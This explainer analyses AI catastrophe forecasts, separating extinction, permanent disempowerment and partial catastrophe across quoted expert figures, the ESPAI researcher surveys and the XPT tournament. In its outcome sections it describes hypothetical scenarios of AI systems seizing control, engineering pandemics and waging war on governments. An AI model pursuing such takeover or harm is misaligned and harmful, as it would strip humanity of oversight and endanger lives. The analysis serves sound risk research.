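# Splitting AI catastrophe forecasts into extinction, disempowerment and partial-catastrophe shares

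## Extinction, disempowerment and survivable catastrophe as separate forecasts

A forecast of AI catastrophe estimates how likely artificial intelligence is to cause a disaster on the scale of civilization or the human species. AI researchers, company executives, survey respondents and experienced forecasters have all published such estimates, which are usually called p(doom), for "probability of doom". The term has no agreed meaning. Some people use it for the death of every human, some for a future in which people survive but AI systems run the world, and some for anything that would count as going very wrong. People also differ over the time limit and over whether the estimate is conditional on someone first building AI more capable than humans. Two forecasters who both say 20% may therefore expect quite different futures.

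Press coverage in September 2026 set several of these numbers next to each other. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team (alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend), backed Coxon in public and put a number on the danger. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* listed Hubinger's figure alongside those of Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning computer scientist, Elon Musk, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as parts of one long-running debate over p(doom). Axios did add that "doom" is a catch-all. Three of the four figures look like this once the event, the deadline and the conditions have columns of their own:

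| Speaker and date | Event | Probability | Time limit | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Over 10% | The next decade | None stated |
| Amodei, September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% | None | None stated |
| Hinton, December 2024 | Human extinction | 10% to 20% | 30 years | None in this interview; superintelligence in another report |

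Hubinger's forecast is the most precise of the three because the post, which Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* quotes at length, names both the event and the deadline. Hubinger added that the risk from present models is low, and that the worry is superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arising from systems that improve themselves. Hubinger describes this as the source of the risk, not as a condition of the forecast, so the 10% appears to already allow for the chance that no such system exists by 2036. Coxon's post gave an earlier deadline, the end of the decade, and no probability, though a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), credited Hubinger's 10% to Coxon. As GDN Online noted, Hubinger did not explain how AI would wipe people out. The post also gives no probability for a future in which humans survive without control, so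 Hubinger's total for all the bad outcomes could be 12% or 60%.

Amodei's forecast is much less precisely defined. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) glosses p(doom) as the probability that AI destroys humanity, and Amodei was answering roughly that question. Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". These add up to 100%, leaving no share for outcomes in between. A disaster that killed a hundred million people before governments contained it would have to count as one or the other, and the answer doesn't specify which. In 2023, according to Fortune (2023), Amodei put the risk that "this will go wrong" at "maybe 10% or 20%". Neither statement defines its event, so the later 25% is weak evidence that Amodei had become more alarmed. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei warned of what Axios' *Behind the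 Curtain* (2026) summarized as "civilization-level damage", which is also broader than extinction.

Hinton usually makes the event clear, but the probability, time frame and conditions vary. NDTV reported the version in the table, from a BBC radio interview. Fortune gives the same 10% to 20% as the chance that AI wipes out humans after superintelligence is developed, which is a conditional probability and can differ greatly from the unconditional one. If superintelligence had an even chance of arriving within the 30 years, and extinction could come no other way, a conditional 10% to 20% would become an unconditional 5% to 10% at most. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that Hinton gave a 20% chance of "catastrophic harm" within 20 years, while warning that such numbers are "all just gut feelings". In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC that 10% was a not unreasonable figure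 for extinction, though nobody knew how to estimate it. According to 凤凰网's account of the same interview, Hinton said the danger might now be ten years away or less, whereas he had once thought it was 30 to 50 years away. If the 10% applies to that shorter period, it is a far more alarming forecast than 10% over 30 years.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, attacked Hinton's number that autumn as unscientific. Hinton replied in an October interview with the *Guardian*, reported in 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), that he was not predicting anything and only wanted to convey that something extremely serious had a real chance of happening. He added that nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of rolling over. It is reasonable to use a number this way in a public warning, but it makes Hinton's figure a poor basis for calculations.

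### The three outcomes

*Extinction* means the death of all humans, though some forecasting questions count any population below 5,000 as extinct. One scenario starts from a mechanism that *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) attributes to Hinton, in which an AI system working toward some other goal derives subgoals that lead it to get rid of people. In this scenario, such systems already run the power plants and factories without human labor. They release several engineered diseases at once and then destroy the settlements that escaped infection. The last step is essential because people live scattered across the planet and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out, a process that devastates global institutions would still need some further mechanism to reach everyone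 who survived.

*Permanent disempowerment* means that humans survive but permanently lose the ability to steer their collective future. It could happen slowly, as ministries, armies and companies hand one decision after another to AI systems because the systems decide better and faster. Eighty years later, people might be healthy and rich and still hold elections, but no parliament or court could overrule or replace the systems. It could also happen quickly, through an *AI takeover*, in which AI systems that humans do not control gain decisive power over the world. A takeover is an event that may lead to permanent disempowerment, to extinction, or to neither if people regain control.

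*Partial catastrophe* means a disaster with very large losses that humanity survives with its control over the future intact or recoverable. For example, a small group could use an AI system to design a pathogen that kills 800 million people. Trade might collapse for a decade, but governments would hold on, rebuild, and put AI under much stricter rules. In a November 2026 interview, Hinton warned of an AI "Chernobyl", comparing the risk to a disaster that the world survived (Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*). None of the three figures in the table covers only this kind of event.

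Splitting forecasts by outcome is different from splitting them by cause. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad paths, humans weaponizing AI and humans losing control of it, but neither leads to only one kind of outcome. A weapon could kill everyone, and people could lose control of a system, suffer terribly, and then switch it off. The cause still affects how much an argument should change a forecast. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman doubts that AI is near the self-sustaining improvement that Hubinger fears. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) argues that improving particular components under human direction is a radically different achievement. Anyone persuaded by this should cut Hubinger's figure heavily, but has much less reason to cut the chance that somebody uses AI to build a weapon.

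Klainerman also quotes the one-sentence statement that hundreds of AI researchers signed in 2023, which concerns only "the risk of extinction from AI". Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it, but his own probability estimate covers more than extinction.

### Existential catastrophe

Much of the literature uses a category wider than extinction, called existential catastrophe. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord uses the term for extinction or any other permanent destruction of most of humanity's potential, and Nick Bostrom drew a similar distinction in 2002. A plague that killed three billion people would not qualify if the survivors could rebuild, but a bloodless takeover might if nobody could ever reverse it. A person's probability of existential catastrophe should therefore never be lower than their probability of extinction over the same period, and it can be much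 higher.

Sienicki and Sienicki turn this family into a list. Their paper, from October 2026, analyzes how failures involving AI might escalate, and it distinguishes three "endpoints":

- human extinction, when no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains;
- irreversible civilizational collapse, when people may survive but permanently lose the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilization;
- permanent human disempowerment, when humanity loses meaningful influence over civilization's long-term course and every realistic means of getting it back.

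The middle item, irreversible collapse, fits awkwardly into a split between extinction, disempowerment and partial catastrophe. Its survivors may not be under any AI system's control, but it belongs with the existential outcomes because they cannot recover. A forecaster who looks only at the number of survivors could mistake it for a partial catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki count extinction as existential on the assumption that humanity's prospects end with the species. They note that someone who thinks successors could carry on those prospects would have to classify it differently.

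Extinction also counts as loss of human agency if that term is defined broadly, so the two forecasts can overlap. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to extinction and 15% to permanent loss of human agency, leaving collapse aside. If the 15% includes worlds where everyone has died, the total is 15%, of which disempowerment accounts for only 5 points. If the 15% covers only worlds with survivors, the total is 25%. Extinction's share of the total is two-thirds in the first case and two-fifths in the second. Defining disempowerment so that humans survive it, as above, removes the overlap.

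Another part of the paper's accounting shows where partial catastrophe belongs. Let C be a civilization-scale disaster involving AI, and let E be the event that the world reaches at least one of the three endpoints. Then

P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C).

The first term equals P(C) × (1 − Q), where Q is the probability of avoiding every endpoint if the disaster happens. Sienicki and Sienicki decline to estimate any of these quantities, so the numbers here are invented. If the disaster has a 20% chance of happening and Q is 90%, partial catastrophe has a probability of 18% and the existential endpoints have a probability of 2%. But humans might also lose control gradually, without a disaster. If that has a probability of 3%, the existential total is 5%, and more than half of it lies outside the disaster branch. A forecaster who only asks how many disasters lead to an existential endpoint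 will miss that part.

### Deaths and lasting control

The outcomes therefore lie on two scales, one for how many people die and one for whether the survivors keep control of their future or can regain it. Four scenarios mark out the corners:

| | Control kept or recoverable | Control lost for good |
|---|---|---|
| **Few deaths** | Runaway AI agents freeze the world's payment systems for a month, until engineers shut them down. | AI systems gain command of armies and governments without a fight. People live on in comfort and have no say. |
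| **Billions of deaths** | An AI-designed pandemic kills half of humanity. The surviving states rebuild and keep AI under control. | AI systems win a war against human governments and leave a remnant population with no way back to power. |

The lower left cell is a partial catastrophe, and both cells on the right are permanent disempowerment. Extinction is the extreme of both scales, past the lower right corner, because it leaves nobody to hold control. Events in the upper left cell may be extremely expensive, but they kill relatively few people.

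Grouping these scenarios by deaths, as the rows do, puts the permanent but bloodless takeover in the same category as the month-long freeze of payment systems. If they are grouped by control instead, as in the columns, the payment freeze falls in the same category as the pandemic that kills four billion people. Questions about deaths and control are both valid, but we can infer very little about one from an answer to the other.

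The difference matters for economic models that weigh faster growth from AI against the risk of catastrophe. After extinction, nobody is alive to consume anything. After disempowerment, production may be enormous, but humans have no say in who gets it. After a partial catastrophe, output falls but can recover. Such a model needs a separate yearly risk for each outcome, which can't be derived from a single p(doom).

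Forecasters have tried to separate the outcomes by question wording and by number of deaths. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which surveys researchers who have published at leading AI venues, names the outcome in the question, so the shares depend on which outcomes each question combines. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, set one death threshold for catastrophe and a far more severe one for extinction. The difference between the two forecasts gives the probability of a disaster that humanity survives.

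The remaining method is a conditional chain, which first asks how likely a takeover is and then asks how many people would die if it happened. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, reasoned in this order. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". In the statement that Axios reported, Christiano expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they built it without more robust alignment, and said that "most people could die" if that happened. Most people is not all people, and "could" leaves the second step without a number. With numbers the chain reads

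P(extinction through takeover) = P(takeover) × P(everyone dies, given takeover).

If the chance of a takeover is 20% and the chance that a takeover kills everyone is 25%, the forecast would be 5% for extinction by this route and 15% for a takeover that some people survive. The 15% counts as disempowerment only if the loss of control is permanent. Extinction without a takeover, for instance from a weapon that humans build with AI, needs a separate estimate. Estimating each step also shows disagreements that a single figure hides. One forecaster may put extinction at almost zero because they think powerful AI is far away, another because they think it will be safe enough, and a third because they think AI systems that seized power would have no reason to kill everyone. The third may still think a takeover is quite likely.

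## Surveys that ask about extinction and disempowerment in one question

In a widely quoted survey result, the median AI researcher put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%. The result comes from ESPAI, a survey that the research group AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. AI Impacts asked for the chance that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This is a bundled question, meaning one that asks for a single probability covering two or more distinct outcomes. Researchers can give the same answer whether they expect everyone to die or expect people to live on under AI control.

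### Who took the survey

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported on the 2022 and 2023 editions of the survey together in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (*Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, October 2025). For the 2023 edition, they tried to reach everyone who had published the year before at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They found working email addresses for 18,459 people, of whom 2,778 (15%) responded. The smaller 2022 edition went to a random half of the people who had published at two of the conferences, and 738 (17%) took part.

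With a response rate this low, the results could be skewed if researchers who fear AI were keener to take part. The team tried to prevent this by describing the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress" and by paying respondents $50. They also compared random samples of people who did and did not respond. Researchers in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, but this matters little for the risk figures because industry and academia had the same median. People from Asia were also somewhat less likely to respond. The median for researchers who had studied there was 10%, against 5% for Europe and North America, so a representative sample might have given slightly higher answers.

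Katja Grace, who leads the survey, reported in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods that the median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. This is good evidence that people already strongly worried about AI did not produce the median, but much weaker evidence about the mean, which depends heavily on the highest answers. If a tenth of the respondents averaged 60%, they alone would contribute 6 percentage points to a mean of 16%.

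### Three versions of the question

Towards the end of the 2023 survey, each respondent saw one of three versions of the extinction question. A random half of them got the general version and about a quarter got each of the others:

- The general version covers "future AI advances" causing extinction or similar disempowerment, with no time limit.
- The control version covers "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing the same outcomes, also with no time limit.
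- The 100-year version repeats the general version and adds "within the next 100 years".

AI Impacts had already used the first two in 2022 and added the third in 2023. In a preprint with the same title as the journal paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) gave the statistics for each:

| Version | Year | Answers | Median | Mean | Standard deviation | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
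| General | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | 22.1 points | 19 points |
| General | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23 points | 19 points |
| Control | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | 26.2 points | 29 points |
| Control | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26 points | 29 points |
| 100-year | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 points | 19.9 points |

The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the answers. A range of 19 points around a median of 5% means that researchers disagreed a great deal. In every row the mean is two to three times the median, because a minority gave very high answers. The median of 5% represents the typical researcher's view, while the mean of 16% gives every researcher's probability equal weight.

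The answers barely changed between 2022 and 2023, even though ChatGPT came out in between. Over the same period, the respondents' forecast for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers moved from 2060 to 2047. These results are compatible because the general and control versions of the question have no deadline, and an event can come sooner without becoming more likely to happen eventually.

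The mean answer was 14.4% for the 100-year version and 16.2% for the general version. If the two random groups are comparable, researchers expect nearly nine-tenths of the total risk to fall within a century. That ratio is rough because the difference between the means is not much larger than sampling error, but it suggests that few respondents had the very distant future in mind.

All of these figures predate the last three years of AI progress. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and described the new results as "coming soon" around the time the 2023 results appeared in the journal.

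### What "extremely bad" meant

AI Impacts added the extinction question because an older question was too vague. Since 2016 it has asked respondents to suppose that machines able to outperform humans at every task will exist at some point, and to divide 100% probability between five categories for the overall long-run effect on humanity: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the last category was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

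The example in brackets names extinction, but "extremely bad" could also cover outcomes such as a permanent dictatorship or a war that killed a billion people. *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) explains that AI Impacts added the general and control versions in 2022 to check what respondents meant. If they had mainly meant disasters milder than extinction, their answers to a question about extinction or something equally severe should have been much lower. Those answers were not much lower, with medians of 5% and 10%, and AI Impacts guessed that much of the "extremely bad" category referred to disasters on the level of extinction.

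The means support this guess in 2022 but much less so in 2023:

| | "Extremely bad", five-category question | General version of the extinction question |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, 2022 | 14% | 15.7% |
| Mean, 2023 | 9% | 16.2% |
| Gave at least 10%, 2023 | 38% | 47% |

Extinction and a disempowerment of similar severity should both count as extremely bad outcomes, so the figures in the first column should be at least as high as those in the second. The five-category question is also conditional on very powerful AI existing, which should raise its answers further. Yet in 2023 its mean was little more than half that of the general version. The layout may have lowered the answers, because respondents who split 100% across five categories have less to give each one. Some respondents may also not regard every permanent loss of control as extremely bad. A researcher who imagines people living comfortably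 under AI rule might put that future under "on balance bad" or even "neutral", but still count it when a question mentions disempowerment by name.

Everyone who finished the survey answered both the five-category question and one version of the extinction question, and AI Impacts has published the anonymized data. Comparing each person's two answers could show whether the gap comes from a few respondents or from most of them. Even a perfect match would confirm only how severe the imagined disasters were, not how many of them were extinctions.

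### The narrower event got the higher answer

The control version got a median of 10% and the general version got 5%, although the general version should get the higher probability. If humans fail to control advanced AI systems and go extinct as a result, then advances in AI have caused human extinction, so every event in the control version also counts under the general version. The general version also covers other cases, such as a terrorist group using an obedient AI system to design a pathogen. The mean was also higher for the control version in both years.

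Each respondent saw only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves. AI Impacts assigned people at random, so the groups should differ only by chance, which could still explain part of the gap. In 2023 the groups were large, and their means differed by 3.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.2 points, calculated from the published standard deviations. If the wording had no effect, a gap that large would arise in fewer than one in a hundred surveys. The 2022 gap of 4.8 points is weaker evidence on its own, because each group had only about 150 people, but it is in the same direction.

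Rounding explains most of the difference between the medians. People tend to answer with round numbers such as 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few respondents change their answers. In 2023, 47% of the general group and 51% of the control group answered 10% or more. If a little over 3% of the general group had moved up to 10%, the two medians would have been identical. "Twice as likely" therefore describes the difference poorly. Rounding explains much less of the gap in the means, which do not jump in this way.

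The remaining possible explanation is the wording. In 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people often judge a detailed story to be more probable than a broader event that contains it, because the details make it easier to imagine. The control version gives respondents a story, in which people build machines they cannot control, while the general version leaves them to think of their own. There is some indication that many respondents would not have thought of this one. Grace and colleagues also asked, for each of eleven traits, how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have it in 2043, and "take actions to attain power" was the only trait with a median below an even chance.

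Some respondents may also have misread the version about control. It asks how probable it is that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causes extinction, which can sound like asking how likely extinction is if humans cannot control such systems. Anyone who read it that way would leave out the chance that humans stay in control, and so give a higher number. The published results can't separate this effect from that of vividness, and both may have contributed.

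Whatever the cause, comparing the versions cannot show how much of the risk comes from loss of control. The control mean should have been no higher than the general mean of 16%, but in 2023 it was about 3 points higher, so subtracting it leaves −3.2% for every other route to catastrophe. An extinction share calculated by comparing the ESPAI results with a differently worded question about extinction alone could easily be off by as much.

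### The bundle in other surveys

Several groups have since used the ESPAI question or something close to it. In February 2026 the organizers of a small summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to make their answers public, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%, with individual answers from 5% to 95%. The respondents had chosen to work on existential risk, so their high numbers are not surprising. Unlike ESPAI's question, this one does not mention AI, and one respondent attributed most of their probability to other dangers, such as nuclear war. It also omits the words "similarly" and "severe", so a mild but permanent loss of control would count.

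The attendees' comments are more informative about the split than their numbers. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they said might not be bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no present-day humans were around. A third counted only futures that preserve few or none of humanity's values, and excluded any deliberate handover to a successor species. A fourth wondered how much control most people have over their lives even today. If specialists differ this much about what disempowerment means, the ESPAI respondents, who spent a median of about 16 minutes on the entire survey, are unlikely to have shared one definition.

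A month later, Kestin and Soares surveyed a public audience at a Harvard book talk where Soares argued that superhuman AI would kill everyone (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). They used the general ESPAI wording but told respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". They also replaced the free numerical answer with seven ranges, the lowest being "under 5%". Of roughly 180 attendees, 89 completed the survey both before and after the event. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

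The increase came mostly from people new to the arguments. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about them before, 60% raised their answers and nobody lowered theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised their answers, and two lowered them. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and half of the survey team had co-written it, so the high answers are little evidence of what the wider public thinks. The event does suggest that the split between extinction and disempowerment within a combined answer can differ between groups. After an hour on why everyone would die, an audience probably has extinction in mind when it answers a question about either outcome. People at a conference on the gradual automation of government might also answer 70% but mostly have disempowerment in mind.

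In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general version of the question, word for word, and repeated each query five times (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). The median was 10.0% and the mean 10.2%, with the middle 90% of models between 3.5% and 15.8%. The middle 90% of answers from the 1,321 researchers asked the same question in 2023 ranged from 0% to 70%. More expensive models gave somewhat higher figures, from 7% for a typical model at the cheap end to about 13% at the expensive end.

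The models were trained on overlapping collections of text, which probably include the ESPAI results, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Kauk concludes that their answers are unlikely to be independent judgments, so despite their agreement, it would be a mistake to count them as 241 more independent forecasts of 10%.

Kauk also asked each model for the most likely cause. Loss of control over AI made up 88% of the answers, competitive pressure between companies or countries made up 10%, and malicious use made up almost none. These answers don't separate extinction from disempowerment. The full set of queries cost about $35, so a separate question about each outcome would have been cheap to add. The answers would at least have shown how the risk is divided between the two in the models' training text.

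| Who answered | Changes from the general ESPAI wording | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | None | 5% | 16.2% |
| 59 AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Any cause, not only AI; before 2100; no "similarly" or "severe" | 25% | 34% |
| 89 people at a Harvard talk, March 2026 (before the talk) | AI companies largely unimpeded; seven answer ranges | 40–60% range | 50.5% |
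| 241 language models, November 2026 | None | 10% | 10.2% |

The medians in this table run from 5% to about 50%, but only the first and last rows use the same question, so the medians are not all estimates for one event.

In a 2022 survey of people who publish on computational linguistics, which Grace and colleagues cite, 36% of the 327 participants agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. That wording covers both extinction and partial catastrophe, since humanity might well survive a nuclear war and rebuild. The question also asked only whether such a catastrophe is plausible, so the 36% is the share of participants who agreed, not a probability. Surveys about policy are even further from a forecast of outcomes. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports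 that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. They could hold that position because they fear extinction, disempowerment or a terrible but survivable accident.

### What a bundled answer leaves unknown

Let E be extinction caused by AI, and let D be permanent disempowerment. Since the two do not overlap, a careful respondent to the general version reports

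P(E or D) = P(E) + P(D).

Suppose three researchers all answer 10%. The first means 9% for extinction and 1% for disempowerment, and the second means the reverse. The third notices only the words "human extinction" and answers for extinction alone, but would have added another 15% for disempowerment if asked about it separately. The survey records the same answer for all three, so a reader can't recover the first two researchers' shares or tell that the third's total should have been 25%.

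AI Impacts deliberately asked about extinction and disempowerment together. According to its FAQ, the team wanted to cover scenarios that are effectively the end of humanity, even if some people are still alive. The team acknowledges there that this leaves the extinction share unclear, but says there is "some evidence that the fraction is low". Some respondents mentioned risks other than extinction in their written comments, and AI researchers often seem more concerned about other problems. This evidence is weak. Respondents who had extinction in mind had little reason to mention it, since it was already in the question, so the comments probably overrepresent everyone else.

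Other results from the 2023 survey suggest that disempowerment was not a leading concern for many respondents. Grace and colleagues asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. In one, which is close to gradual disempowerment, AI systems that pursue the wrong goals gain great power and people play a smaller part in decisions. It ranked tenth by the number of respondents who chose "extreme concern". A scenario in which a powerful system with badly set goals causes a catastrophe, for instance by developing weapons, ranked seventh. Concern depends on both how likely something is and how bad it would be, and thirty years is a short horizon for a permanent loss of control, so the ranking is only weak evidence against the idea that disempowerment makes up nearly all of the 5%.

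An open question would reveal more about what comes to mind unprompted. A team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI, and the answer given in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* is "our survey suggests not". That fits the low ranking of both scenarios in ESPAI. It is also compatible with a median of 5%, because a person can give a disaster a 5% chance and still worry more about something they think is already happening. Critics have accused ESPAI of inflating the danger, as in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, but a lower total would still need to be divided between extinction and disempowerment.

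The shares also depend on the time limit. If AI systems take permanent control in 2060 and the last humans die in 2300, the outcome counts as disempowerment in the 100-year version of the question, because people are still alive after 100 years, but as extinction in the general version, which has no deadline. A respondent could therefore give 10% to both versions without contradiction, with extinction making up almost none of the first figure and almost all of the second.

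ESPAI provides no estimate for partial catastrophe. The extinction question excludes it, and respondents could place it in almost any category of the five-category question, because they are judging AI's overall effect in the long run. If an AI-designed pandemic killed 800 million people and two centuries of cheap energy and longer lives followed, a respondent could honestly rate the outcome "on balance good".

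## Tournaments and panels that sort catastrophes by the number of deaths

Asking how many people would die avoids the argument over what disempowerment means. It can also give a probability for disasters that humanity survives, which ESPAI lacks. The main attempt is XPT, a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or other dangers, and the rest were *superforecasters*, generalists with a record of highly accurate short-range forecasts. For each danger, the institute asked about catastrophe, meaning that more than 10% of humans die within five years, and extinction, meaning that the population falls below 5,000.

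### How the tournament worked

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in an interview that the team spent about six months on definitions because earlier claims about "AI risk" covered everything from people finding AI annoying to AI killing everyone (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

Forecasters first answered alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their answers. Next, the organizers merged the teams so that each contained both groups. In the last stage, every team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Participants had to explain their forecasts in writing at each stage, and the explanations came to more than five million words.

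The institute paid for accuracy and for explanations that persuaded others. Few of the forecasters will be alive in 2100 to collect a payment for accuracy, and nobody could collect one after an extinction, so the institute used *reciprocal scoring* for every date after 2030. Forecasters gave their own probability and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and they scored well if those predictions were close. For a forecaster who expects the others to reason carefully, predicting their answers should take much the same work as estimating the risk.

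But a forecaster can also score well by knowing how a particular crowd thinks. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute in 2023, reports that superforecasters beat the experts at reciprocal scoring because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts for years, so their advantage may have little to do with foresight. This matters because forecasters with higher scores gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of superforecasters had a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, less than a quarter of the figure for all superforecasters.

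Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other during four months of paid argument. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, which describes the results, some participants blamed the format. One said feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time they had forgotten the details of the question. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

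About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about AI is common in that movement, so the experts' median is a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believed in 2022.

### The forecasts for AI

Hadshar gives these medians:

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% of humans die within five years | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
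| Over 10% of humans die within five years | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Population below 5,000 | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Population below 5,000 | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The experts' median forecast for a catastrophe from AI by 2100 was nearly six times the superforecasters', and their median for extinction was about eight times as high. Individual forecasts differed far more than the medians did. With the two groups combined, the middle 90% of forecasts for extinction from AI by 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37%, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero.

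Karger warned that forecasters don't yet have a good way to elicit very low probabilities, since most research on forecasting concerns questions with true answers between 20% and 80%. A superforecaster who answers 0.0001% claims to distinguish one chance in a million from one in a hundred thousand, and nobody has shown that people can do this. We can therefore infer little from the 2030 extinction figures except that the forecasters thought extinction by then would almost certainly not happen.

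Both groups thought a catastrophe much more likely than extinction, and the teams' written arguments help explain why. Skeptics of extinction pointed out that millions of people live in remote places, and that an AI system would gain little from the effort of killing them. They also expected people to defend themselves. Others replied that an AI system might use up resources that humans need, or alter the environment for its own purposes, for example by making the planet too cold to live on. This would kill people in remote places too, without the AI system having to hunt for them.

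### Subtracting extinction from catastrophe

If every extinction also counts as a catastrophe, then for any one forecaster

P(over 10% die, but humanity survives) = P(catastrophe) − P(extinction).

Subtracting the extinction forecast from the catastrophe forecast is safe for questions that end in 2100, because any extinction by then must include at least one five-year period with enough deaths to count as a catastrophe. Suppose that nobody has children and that 10% of people die in every five-year period, the most that can die without it counting as a catastrophe. At most 16 such periods fit between the tournament and 2100, so a population of 8 billion would shrink only to about 1.5 billion (0.9^16 ≈ 0.19). It would take about 680 years to fall below 5,000. The subtraction is less safe for a question with no deadline, such as ESPAI's general version, because humanity could die out so slowly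 that no five-year period had enough deaths to count.

The deadline excludes some slow extinctions. If an AI-designed virus sterilized everyone in 2030, the youngest people in 2100 would be 70. Humanity would be dying out, but its population would still be far above 5,000.

Subtracting the median extinction forecast for 2100 from the median catastrophe forecast leaves 9% for the AI experts and 1.75% for the superforecasters. These figures are rough because the two medians may come from different people. Extinction makes up about 25% of the experts' catastrophe forecast and 18% of the superforecasters'.

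Those shares grow with the time horizon, from 6% and 1% for 2030 to 22% and 4% for 2050. A plausible reason is that the AI systems involved in an early disaster could help someone build a weapon but could not run a world without people or finish off the survivors. An economic model that used the 2100 share for every year would overstate the risk of extinction in the early decades.

Extinction also makes up a larger share of the forecast for AI than for the other dangers in the tournament. The superforecasters gave nuclear weapons, for example, a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, almost twice their figure for AI, but only a 0.074% chance of causing extinction. Extinction is about 2% of the nuclear total, compared with 18% for AI. This may be because countries at war run out of missiles, while an AI system with a reason to kill people might be able to continue.

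Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, asks whether the human population will fall by at least 10% in a five-year period before 2100, whether AI would be the cause if that happened, and whether an AI catastrophe would lead to near-extinction, a fall of at least 95%. Multiplying the first two probabilities gives the chance of an AI catastrophe, and multiplying by the third gives the chance of near-extinction from AI. Hadshar listed the results in 2023 as 3.99% and 1.9%, so forecasters gave an AI catastrophe an almost 50% chance of nearly wiping out humanity.

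That share is much higher than XPT's, but the two sources define their events differently, and both differences push the Metaculus share up. Near-extinction on Metaculus is easier to reach than extinction in XPT, because a 95% fall in population would leave about 400 million people, far above XPT's threshold of 5,000. The lower threshold is harder to reach on Metaculus, which counts the fall in population, while XPT counts deaths. About 130 million babies are born each year, or roughly 8% of the world's population over five years. If 12% of humanity died in five years while births continued at that rate, the deaths would meet XPT's definition of a catastrophe, but the population would shrink by only about 4%. Births would probably drop in a disaster, which would narrow this difference.

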